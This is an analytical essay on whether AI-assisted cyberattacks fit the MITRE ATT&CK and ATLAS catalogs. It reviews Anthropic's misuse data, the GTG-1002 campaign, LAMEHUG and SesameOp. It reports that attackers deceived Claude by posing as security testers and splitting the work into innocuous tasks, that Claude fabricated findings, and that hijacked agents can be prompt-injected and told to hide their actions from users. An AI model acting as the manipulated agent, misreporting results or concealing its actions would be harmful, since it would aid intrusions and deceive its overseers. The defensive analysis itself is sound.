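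ClickFix is harder to classify. Robertson and Pennington, who announced version 17 for MITRE, list it among attacker behaviors that are "relatively novel", but the text/plain post discusses its history under the heading "Nothing New Under the Sun". Around 2011, attackers gained access to people's Facebook accounts by persuading them to paste code into the browser's address bar. Browser makers responded by removing the part of the pasted text that made it run. Websites and browsers later added warnings or blocks to the developer console, another place where pasted code can run.

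The security researcher Dylan Ayrey had also demonstrated a clipboard attack, "pastejacking", in May 2016 (Bonderud, 2016). Security Affairs' *Pastejacking attack relies on your clipboard as an attack vector* explains that a page could replace a harmless command the visitor had copied with a different one, and make it run as soon as the visitor pasted it into a command window. Unlike pastejacking victims, who already intend to run a command, ClickFix victims have no such plan until the page invents a problem for them to solve.

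These accounts are compatible if we separate the technique from its mechanism. ClickFix was new enough as a technique to need its own entry, but its mechanism, getting people to paste in code they do not understand, was at least 13 years old. Attackers had moved it from the browser, which had defenses against it, to Windows command boxes, which had fewer. Someone who knew about the Facebook attacks could have asked in 2012 where else people might paste a command, but they would not have known which place attackers would choose or when.

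The dates do not show whether anyone warned about repeated login prompts before attackers used them. If someone did, the technique belongs with Golden SAML, which was also described before it was used in a known attack. If not, attackers may have been the first to discover that people can be worn down this way. Pestering someone until they give in is an old idea, but it could not defeat a login system until companies adopted one-tap approval.

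None of the three methods was clearly new in every respect, but they are weak evidence about how often such methods appear. An attack gets an entry only if someone detects it, publishes an account of it and persuades MITRE that it matters. Attacks that fail any of these steps have no documentation lag to measure. The most original methods may be especially likely to escape detection, since defenders do not know what to look for. The selection here is narrower still, because these three methods became famous enough to be worth tracing. They show that some attacks did not fit the categories and how MITRE handled some of those, but to estimate a rate we would need to know how many attacks analysts examined in total and how many did not fit.

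### What a leftover category can measure

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) comes closer to providing this because it sorts a large collection of incidents into patterns and has a leftover category, "Everything Else". The 2026 edition (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Verizon had nine patterns in 2014 and revised them in 2021.

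A leftover category lets analysts record that an incident fits none of the named types, which is called open-set labeling. Without one, labeling is closed-set, and analysts have to assign every incident to a named type. Suppose a team handles 1,000 incidents a year, and 20 of them fit badly in the first year and 60 in the second. A leftover category would show the misfit rate rising from 2% to 6%. Without one, the team would put each of these incidents into the closest category, and nothing would show that the list is becoming out of date.

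ATT&CK has no entry for "none of these", so its labels can be stretched to cover techniques that don't quite fit. The Malicious Copy and Paste entry covers tricking a victim into pasting in code that then runs. One of its examples is Kali365, a tool that shows victims a login code and prompts them to paste it in to complete a login. The code lets someone log in but doesn't run anything. Kali365 resembles ClickFix in what the victim does but not in what happens next, yet a count of labels records it as a perfect match.

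VERIS, the vocabulary that Verizon uses to record the details of each incident, has leftover options. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1204.004 Malicious Copy and Paste* links ClickFix to "Other" in the VERIS list of malware types. The center's *T1606 Forge Web Credentials* links forged credentials to both "Session prediction" and "Unknown" in the list of hacking methods. "Other" suggests that the analyst knows what happened but cannot find it on the list, while "Unknown" suggests that the analyst does not know what happened, which may only mean that the victim kept poor logs. Their combined share could therefore rise because attackers were becoming more inventive or because investigators were getting less information.

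The 2021 redrawing also makes it hard to compare the "Everything Else" share over time. If Verizon draws new patterns to fit incidents it has already collected, some that used to be left over will now fit a pattern, and the share can fall without any change in what attackers do. The shares before and after 2021 measure how well incidents fit two different lists of patterns, so a fair comparison would sort the same incidents under both.

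Subtracting the published shares of the other patterns from 100% would probably also give the wrong leftover share, because some cases seem to count under more than one pattern. The five patterns that Hylender and colleagues show on their cover add up to 107% for 2025, which is too high to be explained by rounding. The same five add up to 100% for 2024 and 99% for 2026, but the leftover share in those years could still be larger than subtraction suggests.

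Even an accurate figure for "Everything Else" would miss many new methods, because the other patterns are so broad. System Intrusion alone grew from 36% in the 2024 report to 53% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. A ClickFix attack would most naturally count as Social Engineering or System Intrusion, so it would not be counted under "Everything Else" even if it were new. In the more detailed VERIS list of malware types, the same attack falls under "Other". A rise in "Other" would therefore be a better early sign of new methods than a rise in "Everything Else", provided that analysts kept it separate from "Unknown" and recorded what each case involved.

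## How often do attackers who use AI go beyond known techniques?

Attackers relied heavily on a small share of the techniques in ATT&CK before they had AI models to help them. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024) counted the techniques in 667 reports of attacks, published between 2008 and 2022. Of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques in version 12 of ATT&CK, 60 (about 10%) made up 66.2% of all mentions. The most common were mundane, such as copying tools onto a victim's machine or checking which operating system it runs. Another 142 did not appear in any of the reports.

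This baseline shows how concentrated attacks were, but not how often attackers used techniques missing from ATT&CK. Rahman and colleagues took the reports from ATT&CK's own citations and kept only those that MITRE had linked to at least two techniques, so the sample could not include a report of an attack that fitted nothing in the catalog.

The baseline shows that some cataloged techniques are very rare. An attacker who uses AI could therefore go beyond the usual methods either by using one of these rare techniques or by using one that isn't in the catalog. The two main studies of AI use by attackers, both from 2026, measured only the use of rare cataloged techniques.

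### What attackers asked Claude to do

Both studies use data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and bans accounts that use them for attacks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* includes an analysis, done with Anthropic, of 793 attackers who misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their activity to ATT&CK techniques, whether they had Claude write code for a technique or carry it out as an agent. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

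Verizon then estimated how unusual these techniques were by counting the known malware and hacking tools that MITRE lists as using each one. The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known program. One of these rare techniques was tampering with the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

The median of 55 describes the typical request but gives little information about the range. Verizon calculated it from 9,897 observations, so a technique that 500 attackers asked about counts 500 times, and a few popular requests can largely determine the result.

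Verizon concludes that AI mostly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. It also warns that AI is changing so fast that this assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

Heavy use of AI for a technique does not mean the technique works better. Among the requests about getting into a network, 44% concerned phishing and 32% exploiting software vulnerabilities. In Verizon's separate data on actual breaches, attackers got in through phishing in 16% of cases, the same as a year earlier. The share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose from 20% to 31%, but the data do not show how much of that rise, if any, was due to AI.

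In June, three Anthropic employees published a longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They studied 832 banned accounts and recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in v18, the version of ATT&CK then in use. The most common use of Claude was developing malware, which 560 accounts did. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. More than half of all accounts used it for Impair Defenses, an entry that MITRE had replaced before the study came out.

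Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which combines the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. ARiES adds these components, so an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. ARiES measures how worrying a case is, not how novel it is or whether the attack will succeed.

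The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most of this shift was probably from low to medium, since Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of its 793 attackers were at high or critical risk. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also saw more attackers asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Requests involving Account Discovery (finding out what user accounts exist) rose by 8.9%, while those involving phishing fell by 8.6%.

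The attackers did not use a wider range of techniques as their risk scores rose. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so one explains about 7% of the variation in the other. Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

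Lateral movement was a better sign of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this gap may come from how the score is calculated, because an attacker already moving around a victim's network tends to rate higher on impact.

### How the two samples relate

Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data, then extended the period to 12 months for its own report. Nearly all of Verizon's 793 attackers are therefore probably among the 832 accounts in Anthropic's report. We should expect the two medians to be close, so their agreement does not independently confirm either study.

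| | Rahman and colleagues | *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Published reports of attacks | Attackers who misused Claude | Accounts banned from Claude |
| Period | 2008 to 2022 | March 2025 to February 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Sample | 667 reports | 793 attackers | 832 accounts |
| Observations | 10,370 | 9,897 | 13,873 |
| Median techniques per report, attacker or account | 13 | 15 | 16 |

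The numbers of observations are harder to reconcile. The second Claude sample has 5% more accounts than the first but 40% more observations. If the additional month explained the whole difference, 39 new accounts would have produced 3,976 observations, or about 100 each. Verizon's total also averages only 12.5 observations per attacker, which is oddly low given that the median attacker used 15 different techniques.

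Verizon gives 9,897 as its count of malware examples, so it may have left out observations that it could not match to MITRE's list of software. Anthropic may also have relabeled the data before publishing its own study. If the missing observations mostly involved techniques with few known examples, the share of rare techniques would be higher than 2.5%.

### Could the studies have found something new?

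All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study fit ATT&CK, but the way Anthropic chose and labeled the accounts made this result almost certain. It is therefore weak evidence that attackers with AI did nothing new.

Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK, and left out others that Anthropic banned in the same period. Most of the omitted accounts may have been unremarkable, for instance because Anthropic closed them after a few requests. But unfamiliar behavior is harder to describe in ATT&CK's terms, so the selection could have removed some of the cases that matter most here.

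Anthropic could also ban only the accounts it noticed. Its automated safeguards and investigators are presumably better at detecting known kinds of abuse than unknown ones. Attackers who used another company's model, or ran one on their own machines, are not in the data.

For each account, Guru and colleagues summarized the activity, identified the methods described and matched them to ATT&CK entries. They do not mention an option for methods that matched no entry, so they appear to have used only existing entries as labels. If so, methods that fit poorly would have been assigned to the nearest entry or dropped.

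The study puts no upper limit on how often attackers who use AI do something outside ATT&CK, because it did not use open-set labeling. With open-set labeling, a perfect fit would have been strong evidence that this is rare. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent cases has some property, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 832 accounts, that limit would have been 0.36%, at least among attackers like those in the sample.

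Guru and colleagues, who did the labeling, write that ATT&CK has no ID for the behavior that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, such as having an AI agent run a whole attack. Their best example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 ordinary technique labels. Their count of labels therefore doesn't show the gap they describe.

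The count of malware examples can't fill this gap. Verizon says that "rare" here means uncommon or difficult within the existing taxonomy, not novel. Anthropic used ATT&CK techniques as labels, so even a technique with no known examples was already in ATT&CK.

The count is also a rough measure of rarity because it covers malware and tools, while attackers carry out some techniques largely by hand. For example, an attacker can wear a user down with login prompts mainly by trying to log in over and over, so that technique could be common even if few programs are listed under it. ATT&CK's records are also incomplete. *TechniqueRAG* (2025), a paper on labeling threat reports automatically, notes that ATT&CK lacks examples of use for many techniques.

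A well-documented technique can also cover something new. Verizon's method would count an attack through a previously unknown website flaw as using a common technique, because the attack falls under Exploit Public-Facing Application.

The largest limitation of the rarity figure is that it has no comparison group. We don't know what share of observations would involve rare techniques among attackers who don't use AI. Rahman and colleagues' baseline doesn't provide this, because they measured frequency by the share of reports that mention a technique, not by the number of programs that use it. On their measure, the 534 less common techniques made up about a third of mentions. Without a figure for other attackers on Verizon's measure, 2.5% could mean that attackers who use AI are more conventional than others, more adventurous or no different.

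### How consistently people and models assign labels

These studies also depend on analysts or models choosing the right ATT&CK label. Researchers usually measure agreement between two labelers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most techniques are absent from most sentences, so two people who seldom apply a label will agree most of the time by chance.

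For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labeled sentences from attack reports using a list of 211 techniques, then relabeled the sentences where agreement was low. After relabeling, the mean kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, and 49 of those techniques were still below the researchers' threshold of 0.7.

If two analysts each found a technique in 100 of the same 1,000 sentences, they would agree on 82% of the sentences by chance. With a kappa of 0.68, they would agree on about 94%, but the second analyst would label only about 71 of the 100 sentences that the first labeled.

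Other studies report similar agreement. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked whether 147 existing ATT&CK labels were correct, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.67. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports 0.76 for its main dataset. One of the most common causes of disagreement there was text that implied a technique without naming it, for example by describing its effect. Overall scores can also hide large differences on a single document. In one report described in *CTI-HAL* (2025), one annotator made 22 annotations and the other made 19, with only 11 in common.

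Models can do considerably worse. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) compared the techniques that language models assigned to descriptions of software vulnerabilities with labels from MITRE's experts. On the full test of 121 vulnerabilities, 43% of the labels the best model assigned matched the experts' labels, and the model found 36% of the labels the experts had given. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match.

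This score doesn't estimate the error in Anthropic's data, because labeling a vulnerability description is harder than labeling an attack that someone has described. The description says what is wrong with the software, and the labeler has to infer what an attacker would do with it. But two of the findings are still relevant. First, the software discarded any technique ID that was not in the current catalog. Most of these IDs were probably mistakes by the model, but the rule shows how closed-set labeling can remove evidence that something doesn't fit the catalog before anyone sees it. Second, labeling errors seemed to do the most harm to rare techniques. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trained a smaller model on 984 additional examples labeled by a language model, its average score across techniques, which weights rare and common techniques equally, fell from 0.177 to 0.151.

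Guru and colleagues do not say whether people or models assigned their labels, and they give no agreement rate. With errors of the size found elsewhere, the finding that attackers mostly used Claude for well-known techniques would very likely still hold, because a median of 55 malware examples is high enough that many could be mislabeled without changing it. The figure for rare techniques is much more sensitive to errors. It represents fewer than 250 of the 9,897 observations, so moving another 250 from common labels to rare ones would at least double it. The figure could also be too high if a labeler mistook ordinary malware for something rarer.

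### After March 2026

The data in both studies end by March 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and first gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. The data therefore predate any wide access to models with similar abilities.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by the research organization Epoch AI, combines about 15 tests of hacking ability. Most of them measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

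The evidence on finding unknown flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so they may have found more because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library.

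A model can be much better at attacks without using new techniques. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability. This is only one organization's experience, and it concerns software flaws, which CWE classifies, more than attackers' behavior. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. ATT&CK could probably label each part of such an attack, even if the combination were new.

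Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. This period overlaps with the earlier studies by about four months. Anthropic says none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and SQL injection.

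This is better evidence than the 13,873 matching labels, because Anthropic chose the cases for being its "most notable and novel" and still found no new technique. But "entirely novel" is a high bar, and the judgment is Anthropic's own. Several cases were new in narrower ways:

- A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. It gave the attacker an administrator account on at least four sites.
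- A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search for flaws in security products around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month.
- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents rebuilt the malware until it passed.

ATT&CK has labels for all the techniques in these cases, including exploiting public websites, developing malware and disguising files. The cases are new as procedures, and the WordPress attack also used a new flaw. Defenders might still need to respond differently. If attackers can rebuild malware as soon as a security product recognizes it, a rule that detects one particular file will stop working much sooner, even though the technique's ATT&CK label stays the same.

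In a similar case, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the login code that let an attacker get around two-factor authentication. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit's code, which had overly detailed comments and an invented severity rating. Although the flaw was new, exploiting flaws in login code is a known technique.

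This evidence doesn't show what attackers would do with a Mythos-class model. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models or Claude Fable, a related model, and says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do such work. The attackers in its report used older or less capable Claude models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and failed. Anthropic may have missed some misuse, and its report doesn't cover comparable models from other companies.

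More recent incidents suggest that AI agents are becoming a regular part of real attacks. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports on Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. In December, Microsoft linked an AI attack tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The attacker placed web shells on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A web shell is a small program that lets an attacker send commands to a web server. ATT&CK has had an entry for web shells for years, and an analyst would use the same entry if a person had placed them much more slowly.

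## Is an attack run by an AI agent a new technique?

ATT&CK has labels for the individual acts in an intrusion but not for orchestration, which is the work of choosing those acts, ordering them and carrying them out. This omission mattered little while people or fixed scripts did that work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spy group that had used an AI agent to do most of it, and the company now argues that ATT&CK needs new entries.

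### The GTG-1002 campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. It noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them.

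The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. The scaffold connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models operate other programs. A person chose each target. Claude then received small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, that each looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

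Claude then did most of the work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes so another operator could take over days later. People approved the move from scanning to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pattern and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but doesn't explain how it got percentages from them. In one example it gives, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and people spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and people spent 5 to 20 minutes. If we pair the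 shortest times with each other and the longest with each other, people account for about 3 to 5% of the time. "Effort" must therefore mean something other than time, or include stages where people did more, such as choosing and setting up targets.

The estimate could also be too high, because Anthropic sees only what happens in Claude and may have missed work the attackers did elsewhere, such as building the scaffold. Even if people did only a tenth of the work, they still controlled the most important decisions.

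Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That judgment was about the models of 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

Outsiders can check very little of the report. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints an attacker used, so that others can search their networks for them. Anthropic published none and did not name the victims. It shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organizations, but everyone else has only its account, which comes from Claude's side of the connection. We don't know what the victims' security tools recorded, which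 is the evidence we would most want when deciding whether such an attack needs a different defense.

### How ATT&CK recorded it

MITRE first included the campaign in v19, its April 2026 release, as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. The record lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Only two, Artificial Intelligence and Generate Content, concern AI. The first is listed because the attackers obtained access to Claude Code. The other 24 could describe an attack by people. MITRE cites Anthropic's report for all 26, so the record does not independently confirm that report.

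Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques for the same campaign. They name three of them: controlling other machines over SSH (a standard way to operate a computer remotely), exploiting flaws in remote services, and archiving collected data. None of the three is on MITRE's list. The SSH and remote-services techniques both belong to the tactic Lateral Movement. MITRE's list has nothing from that tactic, even though MITRE's description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. A search of ATT&CK's labels for lateral movement, the best sign of a high-risk attacker in Anthropic's study, would therefore miss this campaign.

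MITRE also had to stretch some labels. It created Generate Content mainly for material that helps deceive people, but here the label covers Claude's notes on the progress of the attack. The scaffold appears under Compromise Infrastructure: Server, which is for servers that attackers have taken over from someone else. MITRE comments there that the group ran dedicated testing servers, which coordinated several tools at once and tracked the attack between sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report that the group hijacked them. The comment is the closest thing to orchestration in the list, and an analyst who saw only the label would think of a stolen server.

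MITRE does explain in its summary that the attackers broke the campaign into small tasks and that Claude carried them out with "minimal human involvement". But this information is in the prose, and studies that compare attacks usually count labels, so they would miss it.

### An ordinary profile with the highest score

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's maximum risk score to how it used an agent to link techniques, because the techniques alone looked ordinary. The techniques covered 13 tactics, a profile similar to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts had used more techniques.

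The score is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would have scored highly on threat profile and impact even if people had typed every command. Orchestration directly raised only the part of the score for Claude's contribution, although it may also have increased the impact by letting the group attack more targets at once.

The number of techniques an attacker uses has never been a good measure of danger. A patient spy with one stolen password may need fewer techniques than a clumsy thief and still be more dangerous. The mismatch between technique count and danger is therefore evidence that ATT&CK labels don't measure risk, and MITRE never claimed that they did. Showing that the labels are missing orchestration requires a further argument.

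### The argument for new entries

Anthropic's argument, as Guru and colleagues present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Defenders need shared terms for the behavior that makes an attacker dangerous.
2. In GTG-1002, that behavior was an AI agent linking the stages of an attack and deciding what to do next.
3. ATT&CK has labels for the stages but none for the linking or the deciding.
4. As more attackers build scaffolds, the techniques they use will reveal less and less about how dangerous they are.

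They conclude that ATT&CK should add categories that cut across its techniques, and they have discussed this with MITRE. Their list of missing behaviors includes orchestrating a whole attack, adapting in real time, acting without human intervention and choosing targets autonomously.

The third premise was true of v19. It is probably still true, since none of the nine Enterprise entries that v20 added seems from its name or subject to cover orchestration. The fourth premise is a plausible forecast.

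The second premise is harder to assess because Anthropic describes Claude's role in two ways. In one passage, Claude divides the attack into tasks and assigns them to other copies of itself. In another, Claude performs technical actions inside "a larger automated system", whose orchestration logic tracks the attack and moves it from phase to phase. If ordinary code did much of the sequencing, Claude decided less than the word "orchestrated" suggests.

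GTG-1002 also only partly matches the behaviors on the list. People chose the target organizations and approved the main steps, so it did not run without human intervention. Once inside a network, Claude did choose which systems to pursue, which is a narrower kind of target selection. The campaign is therefore weak evidence for a category about attacks with no people involved, though it is good evidence for one about linking stages.

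### The argument against

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. ATT&CK classifies what attackers do, whatever tools they do it with.
2. The agent in GTG-1002 scanned networks, tested passwords and copied data, as human attackers have always done.
3. AI made this work faster and cheaper.
4. Speed and cost are not acts, so they don't need labels.

The security company Positive Technologies takes much the same view in its summary of v19. It says that MITRE focuses on behavior rather than specific tools, and that AI speeds up attacks without changing the underlying actions. This is an outside interpretation of MITRE's approach. The record of C0062 is consistent with it, but Query Public AI Services is not, because that entry differs from an ordinary web search in the tool used.

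The fourth premise is the weakest. ATT&CK labels a single login attempt with a stolen password Valid Accounts, but it has a separate technique for trying repeatedly until the user gives in to the login prompts. The main difference is repetition. ATT&CK also has techniques called Automated Collection and Automated Exfiltration, which differ from other ways of gathering and sending out data in that a program runs them unattended. MITRE applied Automated Collection to GTG-1002, noting that Claude collected data without human direction.

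A difference in how an attacker carries out an act can therefore be enough for a new entry. Both arguments leave out Strom and colleagues' condition that the difference should matter to a defender.

### Would a defender act differently?

GTG-1002's victims would detect the attack in mostly the same way whether a person or an agent ran it. A login with a stolen password leaves the same record in either case. Speed alone doesn't identify an agent, because attackers have long used scripts that work much faster than people.

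Speed combined with flexibility would be more distinctive. A script repeats fixed steps, while a person can adapt but needs time to read each result. An account that responds sensibly to one unexpected result after another, within seconds, is probably controlled by an agent. A detection rule based on this is reasonable, but the public evidence from GTG-1002 isn't enough to show whether it would have worked.

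Stopping the attack might require more changes. In the hypothetical intrusion at the accounts office, an agent might use the administrator's password, find the contracts and upload them within four minutes. An analyst who reads the alert an hour later is too late to prevent the theft, so the company needs a system that locks the account automatically. This kind of defense isn't new, and many companies already have it, but agents make it more urgent.

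For the AI provider, the difference is much larger. Each of GTG-1002's requests looked legitimate in isolation, but the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. A provider has to connect many harmless-looking requests across sessions. It can then ban the account, which a victim can't do. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing detection signals for multistep autonomous execution and for attackers who connect a model to tools through MCP. These defenses don't help against an attacker who runs a freely available model on a private machine.

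Orchestration still makes a poor ATT&CK technique, because a technique serves an aim at one stage of an attack and orchestration runs through all of them. A better solution would be a field in each campaign record for who or what chose the steps (a person, a fixed script or an AI agent) and which decisions needed a person's approval. For GTG-1002, the field would show that people chose the targets, an agent chose most of the steps, and people approved the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft. This is close to the cross-cutting categories that Anthropic wants. It is also compatible with the opposing argument, because scanning would still be classified as scanning whoever did it. Researchers could also count attacks run by agents, which they can't do with the present labels.

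### Malware that depends on AI services

The same question applies to other recent attacks that involve a single program rather than a whole campaign. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team found a program called LAMEHUG in phishing emails to Ukrainian government officials. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) attributes it to the Russian hacking group APT28 and calls it the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack. The program sent requests to a language model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the model returned one-line Windows commands for collecting files and system details. The program ran the commands and sent the collected data to the attackers' servers.

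MITRE filed LAMEHUG's exchange with the model under Web Service: Bidirectional Communication, an existing label for malware that receives orders from its operator and returns results through a legitimate website. The label fits LAMEHUG badly because the commands came from a model rather than an operator, and the malware sent the stolen data through a different channel.

Defenders would have to change some of their methods. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, Gianpaolo Russo, a MITRE engineer who tests the hacking abilities of AI models, explains that scanning LAMEHUG's files would not reveal a malicious payload, because they contained only descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. Defenders could instead look for programs that contact AI services without an obvious reason, or block that traffic. But LAMEHUG's commands were routine, such as getting the current user's name from Windows, so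 security software that monitors what programs do could still detect them.

LAMEHUG is not an example of orchestration. Russo saw no "intelligent control" in it, because people had scripted its steps and the model only filled in the details. In the same August 2025 interview, Russo expected later attacks to give AI more of the decisions, so that operators could supervise many targets from a distance. About a month later, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, which matched this part of the forecast well. People at MITRE had anticipated the development, but ATT&CK had no place to record forecasts.

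ATLAS lists LAMEHUG as an example of a separate technique, MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands*, whose entry says that constantly changing commands may be harder to detect. MITRE has therefore filed the same behavior under an old label in one catalog and a new one in the other. ATLAS is also an odd place for it, because ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, and LAMEHUG used a model to attack ordinary computers.

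Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes an attack that used an AI company's service but no AI model. SesameOp is a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an attacker continuing access. Microsoft discovered it in July 2025 while investigating a network where spies had been present for several months. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, using a service for building AI assistants. The backdoor picked up the commands, ran them and left the results in the account. OpenAI disabled the account, and a review found only limited use of the service.

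The label that is a poor fit for LAMEHUG fits SesameOp almost perfectly, because SesameOp's attackers exchanged messages with their malware through a legitimate website. Microsoft advises defenders to list which programs on which devices connect to OpenAI's service. Defenders could search for connections to a file-sharing site in the same way. Blocking OpenAI's service may be harder where employees use it for work, but that is also true of file sharing. SesameOp was new as a procedure, because the attackers used a known method with a new website.

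MITRE nevertheless added a technique called AI Service API to ATLAS. Zenity, an AI-security company that contributed to the new material, confirms that SesameOp inspired the entry. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces ATLAS entries, lists it as Realized, the grade for techniques that real attackers have used.

A related entry, AI Service Web Interface, has a stronger case for being treated as a separate technique. MITRE added it on June 30, 2026, and it covers malware that relays messages through the public web page of an AI assistant. If the page doesn't require a login, the provider has no account to disable. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), the full ATLAS catalog, explains that defenders then have to watch for automated browsing and examine the content of prompts. The entry's grade is Demonstrated, so the evidence comes from a realistic test rather than a known attack.

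### When the victim's own agent takes the orders

Attackers can also take control of an AI agent already installed on the victim's system and use it to carry out their commands. MITRE describes this in another ATLAS entry, *AI Agent*. These agents often have permission to run programs, go online and use the victim's other services. An attacker can change an agent's behavior through prompt injection and then tell it not to report its actions to the user.

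The nearest older label is probably Remote Access Tools, which covers attackers who misuse legitimate remote-control software. Defenders can detect that misuse by looking for an unapproved program or a connection from an unfamiliar place. Those checks are less useful against a hijacked agent, because the company approved the program and expects it to run commands. Defenders need a record of what the agent read and what it did next, and they can reduce the danger by limiting its permissions or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Because both detection and prevention change, the case for a separate entry is stronger for agent hijacking than for any other method discussed here.

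| Case | Nearest older ATT&CK label | What the label leaves out | What the catalogs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | One for each act, such as Exploit Public-Facing Application | Who or what chose the next step | ATT&CK recorded a campaign under 26 labels, none of them for orchestration |
| LAMEHUG | Web Service: Bidirectional Communication | A model wrote the commands | ATT&CK used the older label, and ATLAS has Generate Malicious Commands |
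| SesameOp | Web Service: Bidirectional Communication | Only that the website belonged to an AI company | ATLAS added AI Service API |
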